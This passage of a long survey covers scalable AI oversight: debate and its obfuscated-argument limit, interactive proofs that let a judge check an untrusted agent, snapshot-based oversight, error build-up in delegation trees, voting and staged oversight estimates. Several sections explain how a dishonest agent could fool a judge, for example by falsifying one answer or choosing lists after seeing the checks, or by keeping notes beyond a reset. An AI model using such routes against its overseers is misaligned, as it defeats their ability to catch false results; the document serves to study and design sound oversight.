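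The halving game for long computations belongs to the second kind. A stretch of a computation is correct only if both halves are, so ρ is 2 at every level. A computation of T steps has depth log₂ T, and 2^(log₂ T) = T, so Bob and the judge need a number of queries proportional to T. Rearranging the tree doesn't reduce this number. If Alice lists all T steps at once, for example, the depth is 1 but ρ is T.

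Most of these queries do not have to be put to people, since the count includes Bob's own predictions of what people would say. The limit is therefore mainly on computation. Doubly-efficient debate requires asking people only once about such a tree, but only because the honest debaters work through all of its leaves, and there can be as many as qᵈ.

### Assumptions and possible ways around the limit

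The lower bound assumes that each leaf requires a different query. If all 99 parts of an argument rest on the same fact, one query settles them, but the formula still gives a ρ of 99. Real arguments often reuse facts, and for those the true minimum may be much lower.

The bound also applies to a particular tree, and Alice may know a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion, such as one that relies on several independent sources instead of a single chain of reasoning. The protocol gives her a reason to look for one, since she loses if her argument is above the limit. But a robust argument may be much longer than a delicate one, and Barnes noted in the 2025 discussion that robustness and brevity trade off against each other. Barnes also gave an example from Christiano of knowledge that may have no robust argument of manageable size. A model that learns to translate a language without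 seeing any example translations may translate a sentence correctly but be unable to justify the translation in steps that people can check.

The proof's most important assumption is that human judgment is a black box, so people's answers could be reversed on whichever leaves Bob and the judge are least likely to check. Actual human judgment is more predictable. A reviewer who knows that old studies with few participants are often wrong can check those first and may find a flaw sooner than the bound suggests. Nobody has yet turned this kind of knowledge into a protocol with a better guarantee.

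Li and colleagues mention two directions for further work, one of which is to use the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol doesn't require. Bob might then be able to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, since someone who builds an obfuscated argument often can't find its flaw either. Barnes hoped for a similar protocol for identifying arguments that the debaters understand well enough to quickly notice which branch was wrong. The proof that a quick test for primes is reliable is such an argument, but the list of ranges without factors is not.

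The other direction is to drop the black-box assumption, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does. Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could do this with human judgment, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption about the structure of human judgment would be enough.

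## Checking a single agent without an opponent

A debate protects the judge only if one of the debaters can and will expose a lie. A judge who faces a single untrusted agent has to find the lies alone. This takes little work if the agent runs a program whose steps are all known. If the program also asks people questions, the judge may have to repeat nearly all those questions, unless a few wrong answers make no difference or the answers have a special structure. In this section, a judge query is one question to the human-judgment oracle.

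### Programs without human judgment

In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum published a *doubly-efficient interactive proof*, in which the honest agent needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. The agent runs the program as a circuit and states the output. The judge uses random numbers and the arithmetic behind IP = PSPACE to turn this claim into one about the layer of gates below, and repeats this layer by layer until the claim concerns only the input, which the judge can check directly. If the input has n bits and the circuit has depth D and a regular structure, the judge's time is about n + D, up to logarithmic factors. For a million input bits and a billion gates in 1,000 layers, n + D is 1,001,000, while the agent evaluates all billion gates and does extra work to answer the judge. The number of rounds also grows with D, but in 2016 Omer Reingold,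 Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum reduced it to a constant for programs that use little memory. The judge's time in their protocol depends on the memory instead of the depth.

### Why the judge may have to ask everything again

This arithmetic doesn't work for human judgment, and *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no other method can replace it in general. The proof uses an oracle with random answers, which nobody can predict without asking. For some programs that query such an oracle t times, the judge needs a number of queries proportional to t.

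Suppose a program asks people whether each of 1,000 clauses is fair and reports whether the number of unfair clauses is odd. A dishonest agent picks one clause at random, pretends that people gave the opposite answer about it, and otherwise does exactly what an honest agent would do, so its result is always wrong. A judge who asks people about 100 of the clauses has at most a 10% chance of including that one. Otherwise, the judge sees exactly what an honest agent would have shown if people really had given the opposite answer, so a judge who accepts honest agents must also accept the wrong result.

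The dishonest agent needs hardly more time than an honest one, so limiting agents to polynomial time doesn't help the judge. Extra rounds of questioning don't help either. A second theorem covers programs that check a solution only the agent knows. For some of these programs, the agent's messages must be about as long as the solution, even if the judge can make many queries.

An honest opponent would name the clause, and the judge would then need only one query. Chen and colleagues found two conditions under which the judge can manage without this help.

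### Spot checks

The first condition is that the program is *ε-robust*, meaning that its output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. A wrong answer may change later questions, and a correct answer to a changed question doesn't count as an error. Li and colleagues note that robustness is the special case of low fractional block sensitivity in which every answer has equal weight.

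Suppose a program asks a million questions and ε is 1%. Any list of answers that supports a false output must contain more than 10,000 wrong answers. If the judge picks 200 answers at random and asks people the same questions, the chance of missing every error is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. Checking 600 answers lowers this bound to about 0.2%.

The judge also has to know that the list leads to the stated output, without reading all of it. For this, Chen and colleagues use an *interactive proof of proximity*. The judge reads only a few entries of a long list, and will probably reject it if supporting the claim would require changing more than a fraction ε of the entries. When no question depends on an earlier answer, the protocol has three steps:

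1. The agent and the judge run a proof of proximity for the claim that the list of questions and answers leads to the stated output. At the end, the judge names about 1/ε entries to read.
2. The agent supplies these entries, and the judge asks people the questions in them to check the answers.
3. The agent proves that the program really asks these questions. Working them out takes no human judgment, so the 2008 method is enough.

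The last two steps ensure that the entries come from the true list. If the output is false, the true list differs too much from any list that would support it, so the judge will probably reject.

### Why dependent questions need checksums

Suppose the program first asks whether each of four clauses is ambiguous, then uses the answers to choose a second level of questions. Step 3 fails for the second level because working out those questions now takes human judgment. The judge can instead ask for another proof of proximity, for the claim that the first-level answers lead to the second-level questions the agent has shown. But this proof establishes only that some list of answers close to the true list leads to those questions. Although the program's output is robust, changing one first-level answer may replace all the second-level questions.

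Suppose the true first-level answers are yes, no, yes, no, and a list counts as close if it has at most one error. There are five close lists, and each may lead to different second-level questions. The agent could wait to see which second-level entries the judge requests, then answer from whichever list suits it. The judge could then no longer rely on the proof about the output, because a proof of proximity is reliable only for a list that stays the same whatever the judge asks.

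To prevent this, the agent must send a *checksum* of each level's list before the judge asks anything. A checksum is a summary calculated so that no two close lists have the same one. In this example, the sum of the positions of the "yes" answers is enough:

| First-level answers | Checksum |
|---|---|
| yes, no, yes, no (true) | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| no, no, yes, no | 3 |
| yes, yes, yes, no | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
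| yes, no, no, no | 1 |
| yes, no, yes, yes | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 |

An agent that sends 6 can later use only the list "yes, yes, yes, no". That list contains an error, but the agent had to choose the list before learning what the judge would check. In every proof of proximity, the agent also proves that its lists match the checksums. If the errors at all levels together make up at most a fraction ε of the answers, robustness guarantees the right output. The published protocol calculates its checksums from error-correcting codes, which can handle many errors.

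### How the number of levels affects the cost

With d levels of dependent questions, all levels have to share the error allowance ε, so each gets ε/d. The check on the first i levels together allows errors in a fraction iε/d of the answers, and detecting errors that rare takes about d/(iε) queries. The protocol runs one such check for every i from 1 to d, which takes about

(d/ε) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d)

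queries in total. The sum in brackets grows only logarithmically, so the number of queries is roughly proportional to d/ε. This protocol is secure even against an agent with unlimited computing power.

If the agent is limited to polynomial time, cryptography removes the factor d. The agent writes out the list and sends the judge a *hash* of it, a short fingerprint. Cryptographers believe that no polynomial-time agent can find two lists with the same fingerprint. Using a method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, the agent proves that it knows a list that has this fingerprint and leads the program to the stated output. The judge then picks 2/ε entries at random, and the agent reveals them with a proof that they belong to the list. Since the fingerprint fixes all levels at once, the judge doesn't need to check each level separately.

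For ε = 1%, the number of judge queries is as follows, ignoring constant factors and the extra queries needed for more certainty:

| Levels of dependent questions | Agent with unlimited computing power | Agent limited to polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 1,142 | 100 |
| 10 | 2,929 | 100 |
| 20 | 7,195 | 100 |

By this count, 10,000 queries would be enough for 25 levels against an unlimited agent and any number of levels against a limited one.

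The protocol without cryptography also takes a lot of the judge's computing time. For each level, this time grows with εℓD + 1/ε + n, where ℓ is the number of questions. With a million questions, a circuit depth D of 100 and ε = 1%, the first term is a million. The judge can reduce this term by relying on less robustness than the program has. With ε = 0.01%, the first two terms are 10,000 each, but the judge has to ask people 100 times as many questions.

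The number of levels of dependent questions, d, can be much smaller than the depth of the delegation tree. If people answer only at the leaves and no question depends on an earlier answer, d is 1 however deep the tree is. But a deeper tree may be less robust. Suppose a 66-to-33 majority decides every claim in the tree. Reversing the root's answer then requires errors in 17 of the 99 subanswers at every level. A tree of depth three therefore tolerates errors in about 0.5% of its leaves, and one of depth six in about 0.0026%, so 1/ε rises from about 200 to 39,000. For such trees, the work required still grows exponentially with depth.

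### Snapshots instead of cryptography

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), Guan, Kalai and colleagues keep the number of queries near 1/ε without cryptography. They warn that AI is putting cryptographic assumptions under increasing scrutiny, and cite a new algorithm for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography. Chen and colleagues' protocol doesn't rely on elliptic curves, but a practical attack on its hash function would break it.

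In the new protocol, the judge saves a snapshot of the AI model once the model has settled on its list, and restores the snapshot before requesting each entry. The model's answer therefore can't depend on the other requests. Cross-examination uses copies of a debater for the same purpose. The method fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with an image classifier as the oracle. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six pixels, and the program reported whether most of many random six-pixel views supported a given digit. For programs with between 256 and 67 million questions, the judge made a median of 74 to 80 queries, with about a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. At the largest size, the judge took about an eighth as long as running the program directly, while the agent took about 60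 times as long. The judge needed so few queries because the program tolerated errors in roughly 31% of the answers. With ε = 1%, the same certainty would take about 2,800 queries.

### Oracles that are polynomials

Chen and colleagues also found that one query is enough when the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, even if a single wrong answer would change the program's output.

Suppose the oracle squares numbers modulo 101, and the program asks for the squares of 2, 4 and 6. The agent describes the questions by the polynomial G(i) = 2i and the answers by F(i) = 4i², where i is the number of the question. It commits to both polynomials cryptographically and proves that the program produces the stated output with these questions and answers. The judge then picks a random number, say 10. The agent replies that G(10) is 20 and F(10) is 400, which is 97 modulo 101. The judge asks the oracle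 for the square of 20 and gets 97, which matches the agent's answer.

If the agent claims that the square of 6 is 37, the only polynomial of degree two that fits its answers is 4i² + 51(i − 1)(i − 2). At 10 this gives 32 instead of 97, so the judge catches the lie. The false polynomial agrees with the true one only at 1 and 2, so the agent has a 2 in 101 chance of escaping detection. The actual protocol uses so many possible numbers that this chance is negligible.

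The drawback is that the oracle has to answer queries that the program never makes, such as the square of 20. If the oracle represents human judgment, such a query may be meaningless. Chen and colleagues suggest using the protocol for databases, since any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. But the polynomial's value at a new point generally depends on every entry, so someone the judge trusts has to calculate it from the whole database. Chen and colleagues describe the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

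### What the judge gives up without an opponent

Chen and colleagues object to relying on a truthful debater. Spot checks don't need one, but they work only for robust programs, whose answers don't change because of a few errors. Chen and colleagues, like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, argue that an answer sensitive to a few human errors means little. But the contract in which every passage must be correct isn't robust either, since one bad clause changes the verdict.

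Chen and colleagues suggest making programs robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. Suppose 21 people judge each of 1,000 clauses, and everyone would agree that all the clauses are fair. Eleven wrong answers about the same clause would change the verdict, so the program tolerates only ten errors among 21,000 answers. With ε = 10/21,000, the judge needs 2/ε = 4,200 queries, more than the 1,000 needed to ask one person about each clause. This kind of redundancy protects against human error but does not reduce the number of queries needed for checking.

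The judge may also be unable to tell whether a program is robust on a particular question, because it hasn't seen the true answers. For example, a 66-to-33 majority is robust, but a 50-to-49 majority is not. In the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, sensitivity depends on the answers Alice states, so Bob can calculate it. Alice can also choose how to split a claim as the debate goes on, whereas Chen and colleagues need a complete program from the start. They leave open how to check work that nobody knows how to specify as a program.

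An honest agent can also be rejected if it predicts people's answers instead of asking them, because the judge rejects the output after a single mismatch even though the program tolerates some errors. If ε is 1% and 0.5% of the agent's predictions are wrong, its output is correct, but it passes 200 checks only 37% of the time. The judge could allow a few mismatches, but would then need more queries to distinguish an acceptable error rate from an unacceptable one.

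*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes a method that requires neither an opponent nor robustness. The oracle signs each answer with a digital signature that nobody can forge. The agent gives a short cryptographic proof that it has a signed answer to every question the program sends to the oracle. The judge has to trust whoever signs the answers, but doesn't have to ask the questions again. This suits databases and laboratory tests. When the questions need human judgment, however, people have to answer every question and sign every answer, so reviewing a contract with 1,000 clauses takes 1,000 human judgments.

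## How errors and capability gaps add up over levels

A hierarchy can fail even if every agent in it is honest. Suppose a tree has three levels below the root and a fan-out of ten, so it contains 1,111 agents. Each agent answers correctly 99.9% of the time, as long as its helpers were right. If mistakes are independent and any single mistake makes the root's answer wrong, the probability that the root answers correctly is 0.999¹¹¹¹, or about 33%.

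| Levels below the root | Agents | Each right 99% of the time | Each right 99.9% | Each right 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 111 | 33% | 89% | 99% |
| 3 | 1,111 | 0.001% | 33% | 89% |
| 4 | 11,111 | Almost 0 | 0.001% | 33% |

Each extra level multiplies the number of agents by about ten, so each agent's error rate has to fall by the same factor to keep the root's answer equally reliable. If the root must be right at least 80% of the time, the effective depth is one for agents that are right 99% of the time, two at 99.9% and three at 99.99%.

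This is the worst case for random mistakes. A tree whose conclusions rest on clear majorities can still give the right answer when some subanswers are wrong, unless an adversary has placed the errors where they do the most damage.

### Voting on every answer

Suppose three agents answer each yes-or-no question independently, and a program passes on the majority answer. If each agent is wrong with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.1%, this is about three in a million, and the whole tree succeeds 99.7% of the time instead of 33%.

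Voting triples the number of calls, from 1,111 to 3,333, if the three agents agree on how to split their question and share their helpers' answers. If each agent splits the question its own way and calls its own helpers, the effective fan-out is 30 and the tree needs 83,793 calls.

Voting removes only the mistakes that agents make independently. Copies of one model may misread an ambiguous question in the same way. Suppose a tenth of all mistakes are shared like this, so all three agents are wrong together on one question in 10,000. The tree then succeeds about 89% of the time, and adding any number of voters would raise that by less than one percentage point. If every mistake is shared, voting leaves the success rate at 33%.

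Voting increases the error rate on some questions. If each agent has a 60% chance of giving the wrong answer, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, and larger groups are wrong even more often.

Agents that rely on the same source can also make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) models workflows in which two branches start from one source and later merge. When the source fails, quality at the merge point drops by 29%. The paper also warns that correction hides how often agents err. If an agent is right two thirds of the time and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, 90% of the final answers are right, and people who see only those answers will overrate the agent.

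### Reliable computation from unreliable parts

Counting the votes can go wrong too. In 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann gave lectures on circuits in which every gate, including those that count votes, gives the wrong output with some probability ε, independently of the others. He expected that such circuits could still compute reliably, because he saw the brain as a reliable machine made of unreliable parts.

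Von Neumann's construction computes each intermediate result several times and takes majority votes. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), it alternates between computation stages and error-correction stages, as do later constructions. Unger (2007), in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, reports that von Neumann's proof works for three-input majority gates if ε is below 0.73%.

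Suppose three copies of a circuit are each wrong with probability p, and a majority gate combines their outputs. The result is wrong if most copies are wrong and the gate works, or if most copies are right and the gate fails. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, gives the probability of this as

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³).

If the voting gate's error rate ε is 1% and the copies start with an error rate of 10%, one round of voting lowers the rate to 3.7%. Voting on three such results lowers it to 1.4%, and a third round lowers it to 1.1%. It never falls below 1%, because no result can be more reliable than the gate that produces it. If ε is 20%, the same three rounds raise the error rate from 10% to 22%, 27% and 31%. Further rounds bring it close to 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

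The limit is one sixth. Rearranging the formula shows that voting lowers the error rate only if

ε < (1 − 2ε) × p(1 − p).

For p below one half, p(1 − p) is less than 1/4. The condition therefore requires ε < (1 − 2ε)/4, which means ε < 1/6.

This calculation covers only one way of using majority gates. In 1991, Hajek and Weller proved that one sixth is also the limit for every other way of combining gates with up to three inputs, as long as the circuit is a tree, meaning that each gate sends its output to only one other gate. Noisy trees can compute any function with an error rate that stays a fixed distance below one half, however many inputs the function has, but only if the gates' own error rate is below one sixth.

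For circuits that reuse results, nobody knows the exact limit, as Yang (2024), in *Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation*, explains. Theorists have proved only that it can't be higher than the figures in the last column:

| Inputs per gate | Highest error rate for trees | Upper bound for all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
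| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 11 | 31.5% | 34.9% |

An agent that is right 99.9% of the time is far more reliable than these limits require. The tree of 1,111 agents fails so often because it has no redundancy. However, the theory assumes that gates fail independently and send single bits. Agents exchange texts, and two correct texts may share no sentences, so a program can't simply count them as votes for the same answer.

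### The price in depth and size

Evans and Schulman proved in *Signal propagation and noisy circuits* (1999) that noisy circuits have to be deeper than noise-free ones. They measured how much information a gate's output carries about one of the circuit's inputs. If noise flips each gate's output with probability ε, each gate reduces this information to at most (1 − 2ε)² of what it would otherwise be. When ε is 10%, that is 64% per gate, so at most about 1% is left after ten gates in a row.

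A reliable circuit makes up for the loss by sending each input along many paths. If every gate has at most k inputs, the number of paths can grow k-fold with each level. The output can therefore stay informative about a large number of inputs only if k(1 − 2ε)² is greater than 1, which gives the upper bounds in the table. If it is, a circuit whose answer depends on n inputs needs a depth of at least

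log(nΔ) / log(k(1 − 2ε)²).

Here Δ is the information, in bits, that the output must give about the correct answer. If the output must be right at least 80% of the time, Δ is about 0.28. With a million inputs, three-input gates and ε = 10%, the circuit needs at least 20 levels, compared with 13 for perfect gates. When ε is 0.1%, noise hardly changes the minimum depth.

Noise can also increase the number of gates a computation needs. Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks*, studied how many gates it takes to decide whether an odd number of n bits are 1. The number is proportional to n with perfect gates, but on the order of n log n with noisy ones.

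The reason is that misreading any one bit reverses the answer. Suppose each of a million bits goes to two gates, and each gate misreads an incoming bit 1% of the time. Both gates will misread about one bit in 10,000, so the circuit receives about 100 bits only in the wrong form, and its answer is no better than a guess. As the number of bits, n, grows, the number of gates that read each bit must grow in proportion to log n.

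Dobrushin and Ortyukov showed that increasing size by a logarithmic factor is enough for every function, and Pippenger showed that a constant factor is enough for many of them. If failures are independent, redundancy therefore requires only a modest increase in size, even for very large computations.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016, Christiano described the same problem for amplification, where the many calls in each round multiply the chance of a bad answer. He suggested alternating these rounds with *reliability amplification*, in which several copies of an agent work together to fail less often than one copy would.

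For example, suppose a round makes ten calls, any bad answer spoils the result, and three copies of the new agent then vote. If the old agent fails 0.1% of the time, the ten calls raise the failure rate to 1% and the vote lowers it to 0.03%, so each full cycle makes the agent more reliable as well as more capable. If the old agent fails 1% of the time, the calls raise the rate to 9.6% and the vote lowers it only to 2.6%, so failures build up over the cycles. The break-even failure rate is about 0.35%. In practice, errors by the human and in the training process would also limit the agent's reliability.

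A simple vote requires a single right answer. If an agent chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and its copies can't agree on a good one, the failure rate stays at 1%. In Christiano's version, three agents discuss the question and propose one answer each. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. For a task with many steps, the agents also have to agree on a plan, so that the others can continue if one fails.

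The discussion takes up part of each agent's node budget. It also gives a bad agent some influence even if the other two reject its proposal, since an agent much cleverer than the others might persuade them to pick the worse of their own two proposals. The scheme relies on failures being rare for every question, so it doesn't help with a question that most copies get wrong.

### A million steps without an error

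*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, where one mistake ruins the solution. A player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that had to write out the whole solution usually failed with more than five or six disks.

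In this experiment, a program made a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for every move. Each call included the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but not the rest of the history. The model returned the next move and the new position.

For each move, the program collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability

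1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Raising this to the power s gives the chance of getting s moves right in a row. With p = 99.9%, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and a lead of three would give a 99.9% chance. Even for a trillion moves, a lead of five would be enough.

The expected number of calls is about

s × k / (2p − 1).

The necessary lead k grows in proportion to log s, so the total number of calls grows as s log s. With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the puzzle takes about 3.15 million calls, plus replacements for any answers the program discards. For agents that are usually right, this rule also takes fewer calls than always asking three. In the tree of 1,111 agents, a lead of two would take about 2,226 calls instead of 3,333 and succeed slightly more often.

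The formula also shows why each call should make only one move. If a call made several moves, two votes would agree only if every move matched, which is rare for long sequences. With p = 99.9% and 10,000 moves per call, solving the puzzle would cost about 15,000 times as much.

With a required lead of three votes, the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Most moves needed only three votes, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further vote.

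However, the mistakes were not fully independent. Answers longer than about 700 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The program therefore discarded answers that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. If mistakes had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they accepted long answers and repaired faulty formatting. Stricter filtering reduced the number.

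One move needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for it, the model read a peg's list of disks from the wrong end. The right answer won because the model made this mistake less often than it read the list correctly.

The experiment shows that voting can control errors over a very long chain of steps, but the agents received a complete strategy, so they didn't have to decide how to divide the task. A program can also solve the puzzle without a language model. The delegation tree had only one level, since a single program made all the calls.

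In a smaller test, agents split multiplication problems themselves, across up to five levels, and voted on each split and each combined answer. With enough votes, they solved all the problems with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

### Oversight in stages

Voting helps when agents are usually right, but a group of overseers may be too weak to recognise a bad answer from a much stronger model. One proposal is to work up to the stronger model in stages. People check a model slightly stronger than their existing tools, then use that model to check a stronger one, and so on. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls this *nested scalable oversight* and estimates how often it would succeed.

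They treat each check as a game between an overseer and the model it oversees. Both players have *Elo ratings*, which chess organisations use to predict results. If the overseer's rating is D points higher than its opponent's, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer 400 points ahead wins 91% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

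A model has a general rating, plus two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Engels and colleagues assume that the game ratings rise linearly with the general rating over a middle range. They stay flat below that range, where a model is too weak to play properly, and above it, where the model already plays as well as the game allows. Engels and colleagues found roughly this pattern in a simple counting game. The overseer has to win every stage for the whole process to succeed, so they calculate the probability of success by multiplying the overseer's probabilities of winning each stage.

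As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the strongest model is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability. The game favours the overseer, giving it a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, and both players' ratings in the game rise point for point with general ability. With n equal stages, each opponent is 800/n points more able than its overseer. The overseer's lead is therefore 400 − 800/n, and the whole process succeeds with probability

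(1 + 10^((800/n − 400)/400))⁻ⁿ.

| Stages | Gap in ability at each stage | Success at each stage | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25.0% |
| 3 | 267 | 68% | 31.9% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 160 | 80% | 32.6% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27.0% |
| 20 | 40 | 89% | 9.3% |

Adding stages narrows the capability gap at each one, which makes each check easier, but it also adds chances to fail. The overseer's lead stays below 400 points however small the gaps are, so no stage succeeds more than 91% of the time. Beyond four stages, the added chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps.

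The success rate depends heavily on the overseer's advantage. With no advantage, a single stage is best and succeeds about 1% of the time. With an advantage of 800 points, five stages succeed 88% of the time. Four stages would need an advantage of about 830 points to reach 90%.

Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the stages are independent. If four stages each succeed 76% of the time, the chance that all four succeed could be anywhere from 4% to 76%, depending on how much their failures overlap. The model further assumes that a suitable AI system exists for every stage, and that a system that has passed one check can be fully trusted as the next overseer.

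Engels and colleagues estimated ratings for up to 14 language models in four games. These were a party game about identifying a hidden opponent, debates before a judge, a search for hidden faults in computer code, and a simulation of an AI company trying to keep control of its system. From the ratings, they calculated the success rate for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of stages:

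| Game | Success overall |
|---|---|
| Party game | 13.5% |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Code checking | 10.0% |
| Company simulation | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is hardly better than chance, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins.

The best number of stages depends on which side benefits more from general ability. In three of the games, the overseers benefited more, so a larger capability gap required more stages. In code checking, their opponents benefited more, and two stages were best for a limited range of gaps, while one was best for larger gaps.

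These percentages are extrapolations. Engels and colleagues tested only single stages, using models from early 2025 or before whose general ratings spanned 274 points, less than the 400-point gap in the calculation. The models were also following instructions when they played the opponent, and a model that resisted oversight for reasons of its own might behave differently.

Developers might also have to repeat the whole process for every new generation of models. If it succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure falls to about one half after 69 repetitions.

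## Delegation depth in language-model systems

The theorems allow trees of any depth, but in most published experiments people or models delegate only one or two levels deep. Deeper trees have worked mainly on tasks that come with a rule for splitting them into subtasks.

Ought tested delegation with people before language models could do the work. In its relay programming experiments, each programmer spent ten minutes on a problem and left code and notes for the next person. Ought calls this unbranched chain iteration, to distinguish it from recursion. In a later experiment, Ought prepared arguments of one to five steps for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. The method exposed some false claims, but participants disagreed so often about individual steps that Ought called it brittle.

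In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. A program cut the book into passages, the model summarised each passage, and it then summarised groups of summaries until only one was left, so the depth of delegation depended on the book's length. People could check each step by reading a short text instead of the book. Readers of the whole book gave the best model's summaries six points out of seven about 5% of the time. Summaries written by people received roughly six points on average. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. An agent given only one passage lacks the information to identify which of its details will matter at the end of the book.

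### Recursive language models

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model itself decide how to split the work. Their system stores the user's text as a variable in a programming environment. The root model sees only the text's length and a short extract from the beginning. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it into pieces and calls a model on each piece. Because the root model can refer to the text through the variable without reading it all, the text can be much longer than the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can take in at once. A short loop can also make thousands of calls, more than a model could write out one by one.

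The researchers set a limit on depth. At a limit of zero, the root can run code but can't call other models. At one, it can call ordinary models, and at higher limits its helpers can write code and make calls of their own. They tested four tasks:

- *CodeQA* asks about collections of computer code.
- *BrowseComp-Plus* asks questions whose answers combine several of 1,000 documents.
- *OOLONG* requires the model to classify nearly every line of a long list and add up the results.
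- *OOLONG-Pairs* requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries.

The table shows scores out of 100. When GPT-5 was the root, the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered its calls.

| Model and task | Model alone | Limit 0 | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
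| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Most of GPT-5's improvement on BrowseComp-Plus came from the programming environment, before delegation was added. Allowing more than one level of delegation clearly helped GPT-5 only on OOLONG-Pairs, a test with just 20 questions, where the average cost per question rose from 33 cents with a limit of one level to 39 cents with a limit of three. Qwen3-Coder gained 24 points on the 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions but lost 16 on OOLONG. Zhang and colleagues attribute its losses to errors in the code it writes. Its helpers make the same kinds of errors when they have to write code too.

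The systems in these comparisons differ in cost. GPT-5 alone cost 16 cents per question on OOLONG-Pairs, about half as much as the recursive version. An agent that could delegate but had to read the whole text into its own context cost more than either, at $1.11 per question, but scored 28.4, still below the recursive version.

Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the tests with other models. Adding a second level of recursion lowered OOLONG scores from 42.1 to 33.7 for DeepSeek v3.2 and from 60.0 to 55.0 for Kimi K2. Without recursion, Kimi K2 had its best score, 86.6, while DeepSeek scored zero because it gave explanations instead of answers in the required format. Each figure comes from one run on 20 questions, so each drop from the second level amounts to fewer than two questions.

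DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds to find a phrase hidden in a long text when working alone, 89 seconds with one level of delegation, and 345 seconds with two. In one of the two-level runs, the model was asked about "magic numbers" hidden in the text but answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics.

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, doubt that recursion is the main reason for the gains. When they removed GPT-5's ability to call other models, its score rose from 59.5 to 65.2 on CodeQA and from 86.0 to 89.7 on BrowseComp-Plus, and fell from 53.0 to 50.5 on OOLONG. Still without delegation, GPT-5 scored 74.1, 94.6 and 60.7 on the same benchmarks when they had it write eight programs for each question and chose one by how often the answers agreed, how confident the model was and how long its reasoning was. They compared methods at equal running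 time, but writing eight programs may still take more computation.

The effect of one level of delegation is also uncertain, since the two sets of results differ. On CodeQA and BrowseComp-Plus, calls to other models helped GPT-5 in the original study and hurt it in the replication, and the reverse happened with Qwen3-Coder. The calls helped both models in both studies only on OOLONG, where nearly every line needs its own judgment and the lines don't depend on one another.

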